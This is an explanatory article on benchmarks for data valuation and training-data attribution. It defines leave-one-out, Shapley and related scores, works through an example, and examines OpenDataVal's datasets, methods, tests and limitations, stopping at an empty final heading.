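# Benchmarks for data valuation and training-data attribution: how they test scores given to training examples

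## What a score for a training example means

Data valuation and training-data attribution are two families of machine-learning methods that score a model's training examples. Data valuation gives each example one number, which estimates how much that example contributes to the model's overall performance. Training-data attribution scores each pair of a training example and a model output, estimating the example's effect on that output. People use these scores to look for wrong labels, decide which data to keep, explain predictions, and work out fair payment for data suppliers. Hardly anyone can compute the true scores for a model of realistic size, so researchers compare the methods using benchmarks, which are tasks with fixed data and rules in which good scores should lead to a good result.

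### Training data and utility

Most models in the older benchmarks are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a row of figures about a patient, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". The training set is a collection of inputs whose labels are already known, and each input with its label is a training example. A training algorithm sets the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its outputs match these labels as closely as possible.

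A classifier may reproduce its training labels perfectly and still do badly on new inputs, so researchers hold other examples back. They use a validation set to compute the scores and a separate test set to judge the result. *OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for data values, used 1,000 training examples, 100 validation examples and, for most of its datasets, 3,000 test examples. If the validation and test sets were the same, a training example could get a high score by helping the model classify one unusual photograph correctly, and testing on that photograph would then seem to confirm the score.

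The quantity that a valuation method divides among the training examples is the utility. For a subset $S$ of the training set, the utility $U(S)$ is usually the accuracy on the validation set of a model that has learned from $S$ alone:

$$U(S)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\left[f_S(\tilde x_j)=\tilde y_j\right]$$

Here $f_S$ is the model trained on $S$, the pairs $(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)$ are the $m$ validation examples, and the bracket equals 1 when the model's answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. When $S$ is empty, Jiang and colleagues set the utility to the accuracy of the best constant model, one that gives the same answer to every input.

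*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019), one of the papers that brought the Shapley value to machine-learning data, defines a training example's value in terms of the learning algorithm, the measure of performance, and the rest of the training set. The same patient's record may matter more to a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) than to a neural network, and its value may change when the task changes from predicting heart disease to predicting the age at which it begins.

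### Leave-one-out, marginal contribution and Shapley value

The simplest way to value an example is to see what happens without it. Write $D$ for the whole training set, with $n$ examples. The leave-one-out value of example $i$ is

$$\phi_{\text{loo}}(i)=U(D)-U(D\setminus\{i\})$$

A positive number means that accuracy falls when the example goes, a negative number that accuracy rises.

Leave-one-out looks at a single situation, the one in which all the other examples are present. The marginal contribution extends the comparison to smaller training sets. For each size $j$ from 1 to $n$, it is the average change in utility when example $i$ joins a set of $j-1$ others:

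$$\Delta_j(i)=\frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{j-1}}\sum_{\substack{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}\\ |S|=j-1}}\big[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\big]$$

At $j=1$ the example arrives with no others present. At $j=n$ it arrives last, and $\Delta_n(i)$ is the leave-one-out value. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint venture among the players, is the plain average over all sizes:

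$$\phi_{\text{shap}}(i)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Delta_j(i)$$

Other weightings of the same marginal contributions are possible, and the general name for them is semivalues.

Ghorbani and Zou argue for the Shapley value on grounds of fairness, using three conditions. An example that never changes the utility of any subset should get zero. Two examples that always make the same difference should get the same value. When the utility is a sum of parts, as accuracy is a sum over validation examples, an example's value should be the sum of its values for the parts. Leave-one-out also meets these conditions, although Ghorbani and Zou fault it for failing them and present the Shapley formula as the only one, up to a constant, that meets them. In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) count leave-one-out among the semivalues, which satisfy all three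 conditions by definition. The Shapley value differs from other semivalues in also satisfying efficiency, which means that the values of all the examples add up to the total gain, $U(D)-U(\varnothing)$.

The condition about sums also connects data values to attribution scores. If accuracy is an average over validation examples, a training example's leave-one-out value is the average of its leave-one-out effects on the individual validation examples. Each of these effects is an attribution score, and averaging them loses information about how they differ.

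### Two copies and one wrong label

Suppose a training set has three examples. Two of them, $a_1$ and $a_2$, are identical and correct, and the third, $c$, has the wrong label. The utility is 0.5 with no data, 0.8 with either or both of $a_1$ and $a_2$, 0.4 with $c$ alone, and 0.7 with $c$ plus either or both of the others.

The full set has utility 0.7. Without $a_1$ it is still 0.7, because $a_2$ remains, so the leave-one-out value of $a_1$ is 0, and so is that of $a_2$. Without $c$ the utility rises to 0.8, which gives $c$ a leave-one-out value of 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1. The Shapley values need the marginal contributions at every size:

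| Others already present | $a_1$ (and likewise $a_2$) | $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
| One | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 beside the other copy, 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 beside $c$; average 0.15 | 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 beside either copy |
| Two | 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 | 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 |
| Shapley value | (0.3 + 0.15 + 0) / 3 = 0.15 | −0.1 |

The Shapley values are 0.15, 0.15 and −0.1. They sum to 0.2, which is the gain from 0.5 to 0.7. The leave-one-out values sum to −0.1 instead.

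The numbers follow a simple rule that starts at 0.5, adds 0.3 if at least one copy is present, and subtracts 0.1 if $c$ is present. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves the general case. If a set of $m \ge 2$ interchangeable examples brings a gain of $\rho$ as soon as one of them is present, each has a leave-one-out value of 0 and a Shapley value of $\rho/m$. With a gain of 0.3, each copy gets 0.15 if there are two and 0.01 if there are thirty. So an example with a tiny Shapley value may add little to any model, or it may be one of many interchangeable examples, at least one of which the model needs.

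Whether the model depends on $a_1$ has two defensible answers, and a method need not report both. Removing $a_1$ alone changes nothing, but removing both copies drops the utility from 0.7 to 0.4. The value of $a_1$ also depends on the choice of weights. A semivalue that counts only the empty set gives it 0.3, while one that counts only the full set gives it 0. The value of $c$ is −0.1 whatever the weights.

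Real datasets contain many near-copies. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related training examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. In *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in random batches instead of one at a time. ImageNet has more than 100 classes of dog breeds, and they expected that removing one breed would hardly affect a model that later learns another task, while removing all the dogs might affect it a good deal.

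Researchers disagree about whether other methods should approximate leave-one-out scores, and the disagreement is less about facts than about what a score should measure. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) calls leave-one-out "the most direct and conceptually faithful approach". *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) denies that it is a gold standard, partly because of redundancy. If a test input is an exact copy of a training example, one would expect that example to rank as the most influential, yet removing it may barely change the prediction.

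### Influential, helpful, harmful, faulty

Four properties of a training example are easy to confuse. An example is *influential* if removing it changes the model, *helpful* if including it raises the utility, *harmful* if including it lowers the utility, and *faulty* if it has a wrong label or a corrupted input. The first three are effects on a particular model, while a fault is in the example before any training.

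An example can be influential without being helpful or harmful overall. Suppose its presence corrects three of 100 validation predictions and spoils three others. Its leave-one-out value is 0, although six answers depend on it. Attribution scores would show all six effects, each with its sign. (Signs need care when comparing papers. For Hammoudeh and Lowd a positive influence improves the prediction, while other authors measure the rise in the model's loss, its numerical error, so that a positive score means harm.)

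Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, show how far an effect on single outputs can differ from an effect on the whole. They define the influence of training example $i$ on test example $j$ as a difference of two probabilities, taken over the randomness of training:

$$\text{infl}(i,j)=\Pr[\text{correct on } j \mid \text{trained with } i]-\Pr[\text{correct on } j \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

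In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, 1,015 pairs of a training image and a test image had an estimated influence of at least 0.15. The pairs involved 888 different test images, 774 of which were influenced this strongly by only one training image. Removing all the training images in these pairs and retraining lowered accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52% on the whole test set, and from 72.14% to 45.38% on the 888 affected images. Almost all of the loss came from those 888 images, so a training image that decides the result for one test image may seem negligible when only overall performance is measured.

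A faulty example may have no influence. Consider a classifier that gives each input the majority label among the five training examples nearest to it. A mislabelled example that is never among the nearest five for any input in use changes no predictions. In experiments, even large numbers of wrong labels had little effect on some models. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) describes a test in which experimenters randomly changed the labels of genetic reads, with probabilities from 0 to 0.95. The predictions of one classifier, a partition model, hardly changed. Those of a random forest (a collection of decision trees) began to diverge only at about 0.75, and a neural network behaved erratically. *DeepShadows* (2020) describes a neural network that distinguishes faint galaxies from image artifacts. Wrong labels in up to about a tenth of its training set reduced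 its performance very little.

Wrong labels can still harm a model. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) reports that models trained on only the correctly labelled examples did consistently better than models trained on everything, despite having fewer examples. *Interpreting Deep Models through the Lens of Data* (2020) found that some wrong labels matter much more than others, so the method with the best rate of correcting wrong labels did not necessarily produce the best model.

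A correctly labeled training example can also harm a prediction. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with its original labels, and examined a 4 that the network had read as a 2. The ten training images with the largest estimated influence on this mistake included six ordinary 2s that resembled the 4. These images harmed that one prediction but were presumably useful for reading other 2s. The researchers also changed a fifth of the positive labels for one disease in a set of chest X-rays to negative. For one misread test scan, only three of the ten training scans scored as most harmful had changed labels, while the other seven had their original ones. Three is still more than chance would give, and the scores were rough because the calculation covered only the network's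 last layer.

Jain and colleagues found the ImageNet classes with the most negative influence on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, and measured the effect of actually removing them. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.16% to 83.64%. The harmful classes included "bookshop" and "jigsaw puzzle". A correctly labelled photograph of a bookshop has nothing wrong with it, but training on it prepares a model poorly for telling frogs from trucks. Among individual images, however, many of the most harmful were mislabelled or ambiguous. One was a photograph of a flying lawnmower, which hurt the recognition of an airplane of similar shape.

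Rare but correct examples make the distinction hardest in practice. Feldman and Zhang measured self-influence, the effect of a training example on the model's answer for that same example. High self-influence means that the model has memorised the example: it gets the label right only because it saw the example in training. The images with high self-influence were a mixture of mislabelled images, outliers and unusual but genuine cases. As a group they were useful. On ImageNet, removing the 32% of training images with self-influence of 0.3 or more lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random 32%. Deleting examples because their self-influence is high therefore removes valuable rare examples as well as errors.

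### Why the true values are out of reach

The worked example needed the utilities of eight subsets. A set of $n$ examples has $2^n$ subsets, so twenty examples require about a million trained models, and the 1,000 training examples of *OpenDataVal* require a number of models with 302 digits. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) identified this exponential time as the main obstacle. Sampling reduces the number of models. The usual method puts the examples in a random order, adds them one by one, records each change in utility, and repeats with new orders. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, this typically takes about $n$ orders of $n$ models each, which for 1,000 examples is still a million rounds of training unless each pass stops early. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) still lists computational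 cost and the dependence on repeated training as important practical limits.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers are an exception. They need no training, and a closed formula gives their exact Shapley values in little more time than it takes to sort the examples by distance. If the model of interest is a neural network, these values are only a proxy for the network's own Shapley values.

Leave-one-out requires training only $n+1$ models, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large language model. The utility can also be too coarse to measure the effect of removing one example. With 100 validation examples, accuracy changes in steps of 0.01, and most single removals will not flip any answers, so those examples score zero.

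Neural networks start from random parameters and see their examples in random order, so two runs on the same data give different models. Estimating one leave-one-out effect with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ therefore takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ runs. Feldman and Zhang calculate that estimating the effects of 50,000 examples with a standard deviation of 0.1 would take millions of training runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) did recover leave-one-out effects for a small network trained on data about concrete, but they were tiny and detectable only with a very large number of trained models.

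Averaging over many training runs may not settle which of two examples is more harmful, because the answer can depend on how the model will be retrained. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) describes two suspect examples whose removal raises accuracy by the same average amount. Removing $d_1$ raises it by 0.1 points in every run, while removing $d_2$ raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten. Someone who will retrain once should delete $d_1$, and someone who will train many models and keep the best should delete $d_2$.

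### Tests with known answers

The true values are unavailable, so benchmarks use substitutes that can be measured. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) sort the common tests into two types in *dattri*, a software library and benchmark for attribution. The first type treats retraining as the "gold standard" and compares the changes in a model's output that the scores predict with the changes after retraining, either with single examples removed or, in the linear datamodeling score, on random subsets of the data. The second type uses the scores for a practical task, mainly detecting wrong labels that the experimenters have planted. *OpenDataVal* includes tests of the second type and also retrains models as examples are removed or added in order of value. Planted errors test whether scores identify faulty examples, ordered removal tests whether they identify helpful and harmful ones, and comparison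 with retrained models tests whether they predict influence. A method may therefore pass one test and fail another without contradiction.

Precision, recall and the F1 score measure how well a method detects faulty training examples. Suppose 200 of 1,000 training examples have wrong labels, and a method flags 300 examples, of which 150 are wrong. *Precision* is the share of flagged examples that are faulty, here 150/300 = 0.5. *Recall* is the share of faulty examples that the method flags, here 150/200 = 0.75. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of the number of flagged examples and the number of faulty examples, here (2 × 150)/(300 + 200) = 0.6. The F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high.

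These three figures require a cut-off between flagged and unflagged examples, but the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) does not. The ROC curve plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of faulty examples it flags against the share of sound examples it wrongly flags. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty example ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, so a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1 and random scores give about 0.5. Deng and colleagues compute the AUC for a ranking by self-influence, in which the examples with the highest values are inspected first.

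## OpenDataVal: its data, methods and rules

Jiang and colleagues built OpenDataVal because data valuation had many methods and no standard way to compare them. The name covers both an open-source Python package and a comparison of eleven methods, which they presented in 2023 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A user of the package names a dataset, a prediction model, a kind of planted error and a list of methods, and a few lines of code then compute the scores and run the tests. The comparison has four tasks:

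- The experimenters change the labels of 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the training examples and check whether those examples get low values.
- They add random errors to the inputs of the same shares of examples and check the values in the same way.
- They remove the highest-valued examples first, retrain as they go, and record how fast test accuracy falls.
- They start with an empty training set, add the lowest-valued examples first, and record how low the accuracy stays.

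### Nine datasets and one small classifier

| Dataset | Examples available | Numbers per input | Classes | Share of smallest class | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| electricity | 38,474 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | Tabular |
| fried | 40,768 | 10 | 2 | 0.498 | Tabular |
| 2dplanes | 40,768 | 10 | 2 | 0.499 | Tabular |
| pol | 15,000 | 48 | 2 | 0.336 | Tabular |
| MiniBooNE | 72,998 | 50 | 2 | 0.50 | Tabular |
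| nomao | 34,465 | 89 | 2 | 0.285 | Tabular |
| BBC | 2,225 | 768 | 5 | 0.17 | Text |
| IMDB | 50,000 | 768 | 2 | 0.50 | Text |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 2,048 | 10 | 0.10 | Image |

Jiang and colleagues converted the text and image datasets into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a large pretrained network produces for each input. They used DistilBERT, a language model, for the BBC news articles and IMDB film reviews, and ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Both networks stayed fixed, so the data values apply to a small classifier trained on the embeddings, and the results do not directly show how much a photograph contributes to training a deep network.

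Each experiment uses only 1,000 training and 100 validation examples, however large the dataset. The test set usually has 3,000 examples, but the two text datasets have 500. The base model is logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability for each class. Jiang and colleagues ran each experiment 50 times and reported 95% confidence intervals.

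Four of the methods (Data Banzhaf, AME, "InfluenceFunction" and Data-OOB) let the user choose how many models to train, and Jiang and colleagues set this number to 1,000. Their main text also lists Volume-based Shapley among these methods, although it trains no models. For most other settings they used the package's defaults, which usually came from the original papers. They acknowledge that careful tuning could give better or different results.

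### Marginal contributions

Seven of the methods start from the marginal contributions $\Delta_j(i)$, the average change in utility when example $i$ is added to $j-1$ others. They differ in how they weight each size $j$, which utility they use, or how they estimate the result.

*Leave-one-out* counts only the largest size, and here it requires 1,001 models.

*Data Shapley* gives all sizes equal weight and estimates the average with the sampling method described earlier, which adds examples one by one in random orders. Ghorbani and Zou call their version truncated Monte Carlo because it stops each pass early, once accuracy comes within a set tolerance of its level on the full training set. The remaining examples get zero credit for that pass.

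OpenDataVal has a different stopping rule. According to the formula in the paper, a pass ends after ten additions, not necessarily consecutive, that each change the utility by a relative amount of at most $10^{-8}$. Accuracy on 100 validation examples changes in steps of 0.01, so only additions that leave it unchanged count. If half of all additions did so, a pass would end after about twenty of the 1,000 examples, possibly well before the model had learned much. The estimates may therefore come mostly from small training sets.

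The number of passes depends on a convergence test. The package runs ten independent series of passes and computes the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between the series with the variation within them and is close to 1 when they agree. Sampling stops when the statistic is below 1.05 for every training example, or after 10,000 passes. The paper gives a minimum of 300 passes, but OpenDataVal's current documentation gives a minimum of 1,000 samples before the first convergence check. The documentation also gives a default minimum of five examples per training set.

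*Beta Shapley* uses the same sampled contributions with unequal weights. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, dropped the efficiency condition, under which the values must add up to the total gain, because they consider it unimportant for machine learning. Two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then control the weights:

$$w_j=\binom{n-1}{j-1}\frac{\mathrm{B}(j+\beta-1,\;n-j+\alpha)}{\mathrm{B}(\alpha,\beta)}$$

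Here $\mathrm{B}$ is the Beta function, a standard function in probability theory. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, every weight is $1/n$ and the result is the Shapley value. OpenDataVal uses $\alpha=4$ and $\beta=1$, for which the formula simplifies to

$$w_j=\frac{4\,(n-j+1)(n-j+2)(n-j+3)}{n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)}$$

With 1,000 examples, the smallest training-set size gets about four times its Shapley weight, and sizes up to 500 get about 94% of the total weight. The largest size, the only one that leave-one-out uses, gets almost none. If truncation also confines Data Shapley to small training sets, that may partly explain why the two methods performed so similarly.

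*Data Banzhaf* gives every subset of the other examples the same weight. Most subsets of a large set contain about half of its members, so with 1,000 examples nearly all the weight falls on sizes between 450 and 550. Wang and Jia (2022) chose this weighting because neural networks trained twice on the same data differ in accuracy, which can change how examples rank. They proved that, of all semivalues, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest disturbance in the utilities before two clearly distinguishable examples can swap ranks.

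To estimate it, they draw random subsets, train a model on each, and compare those that include the example with those that do not:

$$\hat\phi(i)=\operatorname*{mean}_{S\ni i}U(S)-\operatorname*{mean}_{S\not\ni i}U(S)$$

Each trained model contributes to the estimate for every example, whereas one step of a Shapley pass contributes only to the estimate for the example just added. Wang and Jia show that this estimator needs about $n$ times fewer models than plain sampling. They also show that the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue that can be estimated by such a simple difference.

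*AME*, the average marginal effect, is the average change in utility when an example joins a random subset, drawn from a distribution that the user chooses. Some distributions give the Shapley value or other semivalues. The estimation treats the problem as a regression. After training models on random subsets, it looks for one coefficient per training example such that the coefficients of the examples in a subset predict that subset's utility:

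$$\min_{\gamma}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{S\in\mathcal S}\big(U(S)-g(\mathbb{1}_S)^{\top}\gamma\big)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\gamma_i|$$

The vector $\mathbb{1}_S$ records which examples are in $S$, $g$ is a fixed rescaling of it, and $\gamma_i$ is the value of example $i$. The last term makes this a LASSO regression, which penalises non-zero coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022), the paper that introduced AME, proves that if only $k$ of $n$ examples have non-zero effects, the number of models needed grows with $k\log n$ instead of $n$. The assumption that few examples matter is hard to verify, and it has a drawback even when it holds. Jiang and colleagues think the many zeros are the likely reason AME detected faulty examples poorly.

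*KNN Shapley* replaces the base model with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Its utility is the share of each validation example's $k$ nearest training examples that have the correct label, averaged over the $m$ validation examples:

$$U(S)=\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\;\sum_{i\in N_k(\tilde x_j,\,S)}\mathbb{1}[y_i=\tilde y_j]$$

$N_k(\tilde x_j,S)$ is the set of the $k$ examples in $S$ nearest to $\tilde x_j$, or all of $S$ if it has fewer than $k$. For one validation example, number the training examples from the nearest, 1, to the farthest, $n$. The exact Shapley values follow by working inwards from the farthest:

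$$s_n=\frac{\mathbb{1}[y_n=\tilde y]}{n},\qquad s_i=s_{i+1}+\frac{\mathbb{1}[y_i=\tilde y]-\mathbb{1}[y_{i+1}=\tilde y]}{k}\cdot\frac{\min(k,i)}{i}$$

The value changes between adjacent examples only when one has a matching label and the other doesn't. OpenDataVal sets $k$ to 10% of the training set, or 100, so among the hundred nearest examples every match scores 0.01 more than every mismatch. Farther out, the difference between an adjacent match and mismatch shrinks to $1/i$. The final value is the average over all validation examples.

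*Volume-based Shapley* changes the utility more radically. It measures how much space the inputs in a subset span:

$$U(S)=\sqrt{\Big|\det\sum_{i\in S}x_i x_i^{\top}\Big|}$$

The formula doesn't use labels, validation examples or a model. Changing an example's label doesn't change its value, so the method cannot detect planted wrong labels. The determinant is zero whenever the subset has fewer examples than each input has numbers. Each CIFAR-10 input has 2,048 numbers and the training set has only 1,000 examples, so the formula gives every subset a utility of zero and every example a value of zero.

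### Gradients and transport costs

Jiang and colleagues classify LAVA and a method they call "InfluenceFunction" as gradient-based, meaning that the methods measure how fast some quantity changes as one example gets more weight. Only LAVA fits that description.

In machine learning, "influence function" usually refers to a formula that Koh and Liang introduced to the field in 2017. It approximates the effect of removing a training example, using one trained model and no retraining. The formula uses gradients, the rates at which the model's loss changes with each parameter. It multiplies the gradient for the training example by the gradient for the validation data, and corrects for the curvature of the loss with the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

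OpenDataVal's 2023 comparison used the subsampling estimate of Feldman and Zhang instead of this formula, with validation accuracy as the measured outcome. The package trains 1,000 models, each on a random 700 of the 1,000 training examples. About 700 of the models are trained on a given example and about 300 are not, and the example's score is the difference between the two groups' mean accuracies. Data Banzhaf uses the same calculation but draws the subsets differently.

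Fixing the subset size changes what the score means. A subset that includes example $i$ has 699 others, while one that excludes it has 700, so the score compares example $i$ with an average replacement. The scores of the whole training set add up to zero when computed over all subsets of 700. An example that never affected any model would get a slightly negative score if accuracy rises with more data. A negative score therefore means that an example is less useful than average, not necessarily that it is harmful.

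*LAVA* trains no model. It uses optimal transport, which is easiest to picture as moving earth. Each training example is a heap holding an equal share of the earth, each validation example is a hole of equal size, and moving earth costs more the farther apart the two are in inputs and labels. The transport cost is the price of the cheapest plan that fills all the holes. Solving this problem also produces a number $h_i$ for each training example, which gives the rate at which the cost rises with the size of that heap. LAVA compares it with the average for the others:

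$$h_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}h_j$$

A high result means that an example fits the validation data badly. Data values should be high for good examples, so the result needs the opposite sign, which the formula in the paper leaves out. The scores depend heavily on the distance measure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the default distance is sensitive to errors in the inputs, which would explain why LAVA detected corrupted inputs well but wrong labels hardly better than chance.

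### Learned weights

*DVRL*, short for data valuation using reinforcement learning, trains a second model to assign the values. This model $h$ takes an example and its label and returns a weight between 0 and 1. A prediction model $f_h$ learns from the training set with these weights, and training adjusts $h$ so that $f_h$ makes smaller errors on the validation set:

$$\min_h\;\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f_h(X))^2\big]\quad\text{where}\quad f_h=\arg\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\big[h(X,Y)\,(Y-f(X))^2\big]$$

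Reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, adjusts the weights, and each example's final weight is its data value. OpenDataVal runs this process for 2,000 epochs. The weights are learned jointly, and an example's weight, unlike a semivalue, does not correspond to any particular comparison between training sets with and without that example. A different set of weights may work equally well.

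### Out-of-bag agreement

*Data-OOB* takes its name from bagging, a technique that trains many models on random resamples of the training set and combines their predictions. Each resample, called a bootstrap sample, consists of $n$ draws from the $n$ training examples with repeats allowed, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. An example is "out of bag" for a model if that model's resample does not contain it. With 1,000 training examples, the chance that all 1,000 draws miss a given example is $(1-1/1000)^{1000}$, so each example is out of bag for about 37% of the models.

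The score is the share of those models that predict the example's own label:

$$\psi(i)=\frac{\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbb{1}[w_{bi}=0]\;\mathbb{1}[\hat f_b(x_i)=y_i]}{\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbb{1}[w_{bi}=0]}$$

$B$ is the number of models, $\hat f_b$ is the $b$-th model, and $w_{bi}$ counts how often example $i$ appears in that model's resample. If 331 of the 368 models that were not trained on the example predict its label, its value is 0.90. If the dataset has two classes and someone changes the example's label, these models' predictions stay the same. Only the other 37 now match the label, so the value drops to 0.10.

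This calculation shows why Data-OOB finds wrong labels so well. It measures how often models trained without an example agree with its label, not how much the example contributes to accuracy. The formula never compares a model trained with the example to one trained without it. An ordinary example surrounded by hundreds like it scores close to 1, although removing it would barely affect accuracy. A rare but correct example may score close to 0 because models trained without it get it wrong, even though it could be the kind of example they need.

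Kwon and Zou (2023) prove in *Data-OOB* that when two examples differ enough in their infinitesimal jackknife influence function, Data-OOB ranks them in the same order as that function does. The function measures how the average out-of-bag score changes as an example gets more weight. This average is a reasonable estimate of test accuracy, but it is also the mean of the Data-OOB values, so each example's own value counts towards it. Kwon and Zou point out that the usual influence function instead measures the change in performance on separate test examples. In OpenDataVal's removal task, which comes closer to this second meaning, Data-OOB often did worse than random scores.

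### What the set-up decides in advance

The methods work with different information and very different amounts of training:

| Method | Validation examples | Training labels | Base classifier | Models trained for 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,001 |
| Data Shapley, Beta Shapley | Yes | Yes | Yes | At least 300 passes of up to 1,000 models |
| Data Banzhaf, AME, "InfluenceFunction" | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,000 |
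| KNN Shapley | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Volume-based Shapley | No | No | No | None |
| LAVA | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| DVRL | Yes | Yes | Yes | A weighting model, over 2,000 epochs |
| Data-OOB | No | Yes | Yes | 1,000 |

The small validation set hurts leave-one-out most, since a large part of the training set may get a value of exactly zero. Kwon and Zou likewise describe leave-one-out values as often erroneously close to zero. A poor result for leave-one-out in this benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the exact effect of removing an example. A larger validation set or a smoother utility, such as the loss, could measure that effect more finely.

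A budget of 1,000 models also gives Data-OOB a much clearer signal than Data Banzhaf or "InfluenceFunction". Suppose validation accuracy varies between random subsets with a standard deviation of 0.02. Data Banzhaf compares the means of two groups of about 500 models, so the standard error of the difference is $0.02\times\sqrt{1/500+1/500}$, or about 0.0013. If the full training set raises accuracy by 0.3, an average example's share of the gain is only 0.0003. Sampling noise would then be about four times the size of a typical value, and only unusually strong examples would stand out. "InfluenceFunction" has almost the same problem. For Data-OOB, the standard error with 368 votes is at most 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing a label can move the score by 0.8, as in the example above. The weak label-detection results of Data Banzhaf and "InfluenceFunction" may therefore partly reflect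 the budget.

Using logistic regression also puts Data Banzhaf at a disadvantage. Its main strength is stability when training is random, but logistic regression has a convex loss, so repeated runs on the same data tend to give similar models. A neural network's loss has many separate minima, and training can end in different ones. Wang and Jia therefore used neural networks in their own tests, and they note that most earlier work had avoided the randomness by using deterministic logistic regression.

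Data-OOB was also originally tested under different conditions, as Kwon and Zou used a random forest with 800 decision trees, while OpenDataVal applies the method to 1,000 logistic regressions. Data-OOB is the only method in the comparison that uses training labels without also needing a validation set. Someone with no trustworthy held-out examples could therefore still use it, but the benchmark does not measure this advantage because every experiment supplies 100 such examples.

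### Running time and other classifiers

Jiang and colleagues compared how long the methods took to compute 1,000 values on six of the datasets: 2dplanes, electricity, MiniBooNE, BBC, IMDB and CIFAR-10. LAVA and KNN Shapley were the fastest on most of them because neither trains a model. Data Shapley and Beta Shapley were slow. Most of the other methods took similar times, as expected when each was allowed 1,000 models, and Data-OOB had the best label-detection score among them.

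How the methods rank by speed depends on the size of the data. KNN Shapley must sort the whole training set once for every validation example. This is quick with 1,000 training and 100 validation examples but slow when both numbers are large. In Kwon and Zou's own timings on a single processor, Data-OOB with a random forest was 54 times faster than KNN Shapley on 100,000 training examples with ten features each. With 500,000 training examples of 100 features each and 10,000 validation examples, KNN Shapley took more than 24 hours. Data-OOB took less than 2.25 hours on a million examples with 100 features each.

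To see whether the results depended on logistic regression, Jiang and colleagues repeated the two detection tasks with decision trees and support vector machines (classifiers that separate classes by the widest possible margin). They used four datasets, 2dplanes, pol, fried and IMDB, but left out Data Shapley and Beta Shapley on IMDB because of the computation required. Data-OOB was still best at detecting wrong labels, and LAVA at detecting corrupted inputs. LAVA and KNN Shapley scores do not depend on the classifier, so they could not have changed. DVRL varied much more than the other methods. The check supports only the detection results, since it did not include the removal and addition tasks or any neural network.

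### The package since 2023

The current version of the package is 1.3.0. Version 1.1.0 added LAVA and Volume-based Shapley in time for the published comparison. According to Jiang and colleagues' release notes, version 1.2.1 added Class-wise Shapley and an influence function based on Koh and Liang's work. Class-wise Shapley is a variant of Data Shapley that treats an example's own class separately from the others and works only with categorical labels.

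The second addition makes the names confusing because `InfluenceFunction` now refers to the new gradient method, while the subsampling method from the 2023 comparison is now called `InfluenceSubsample`. According to OpenDataVal's documentation, the new method uses only first-order gradients, and the inverse Hessian in Koh and Liang's full formula has yet to be added. Without the inverse Hessian, the score depends only on how well the gradients of the training example and the validation data align. Anyone comparing a result for "InfluenceFunction" with the 2023 figures needs to know which version produced it.

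Development has slowed. In September 2025, the package index Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "Data Centric" keyword* still listed version 1.3.0, released almost two years earlier, as the latest, with 26 downloads in the previous month. For the public leaderboard, participants compute and upload values for a dataset with hidden planted errors. According to its *Leaderboards* page, OpenDataVal splits the values into two clusters and ranks participants by the resulting F1 score. Jiang and colleagues had announced challenges on a selection of datasets, but their package page lists only one. It is based on Iris, a dataset of measurements of 150 flowers, which is too small and easy to separate good methods from very good ones.

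Researchers still use the code for their own comparisons. *KAIROS* (2025) introduced a new valuation method, added it to OpenDataVal as a custom method, and tested it in most experiments with 10,000 training, 300 validation and 10,000 test examples. Even with 300 validation examples, accuracy changes in steps of about 0.003, while each training example is only a ten-thousandth of the training set.

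## Finding mislabelled examples

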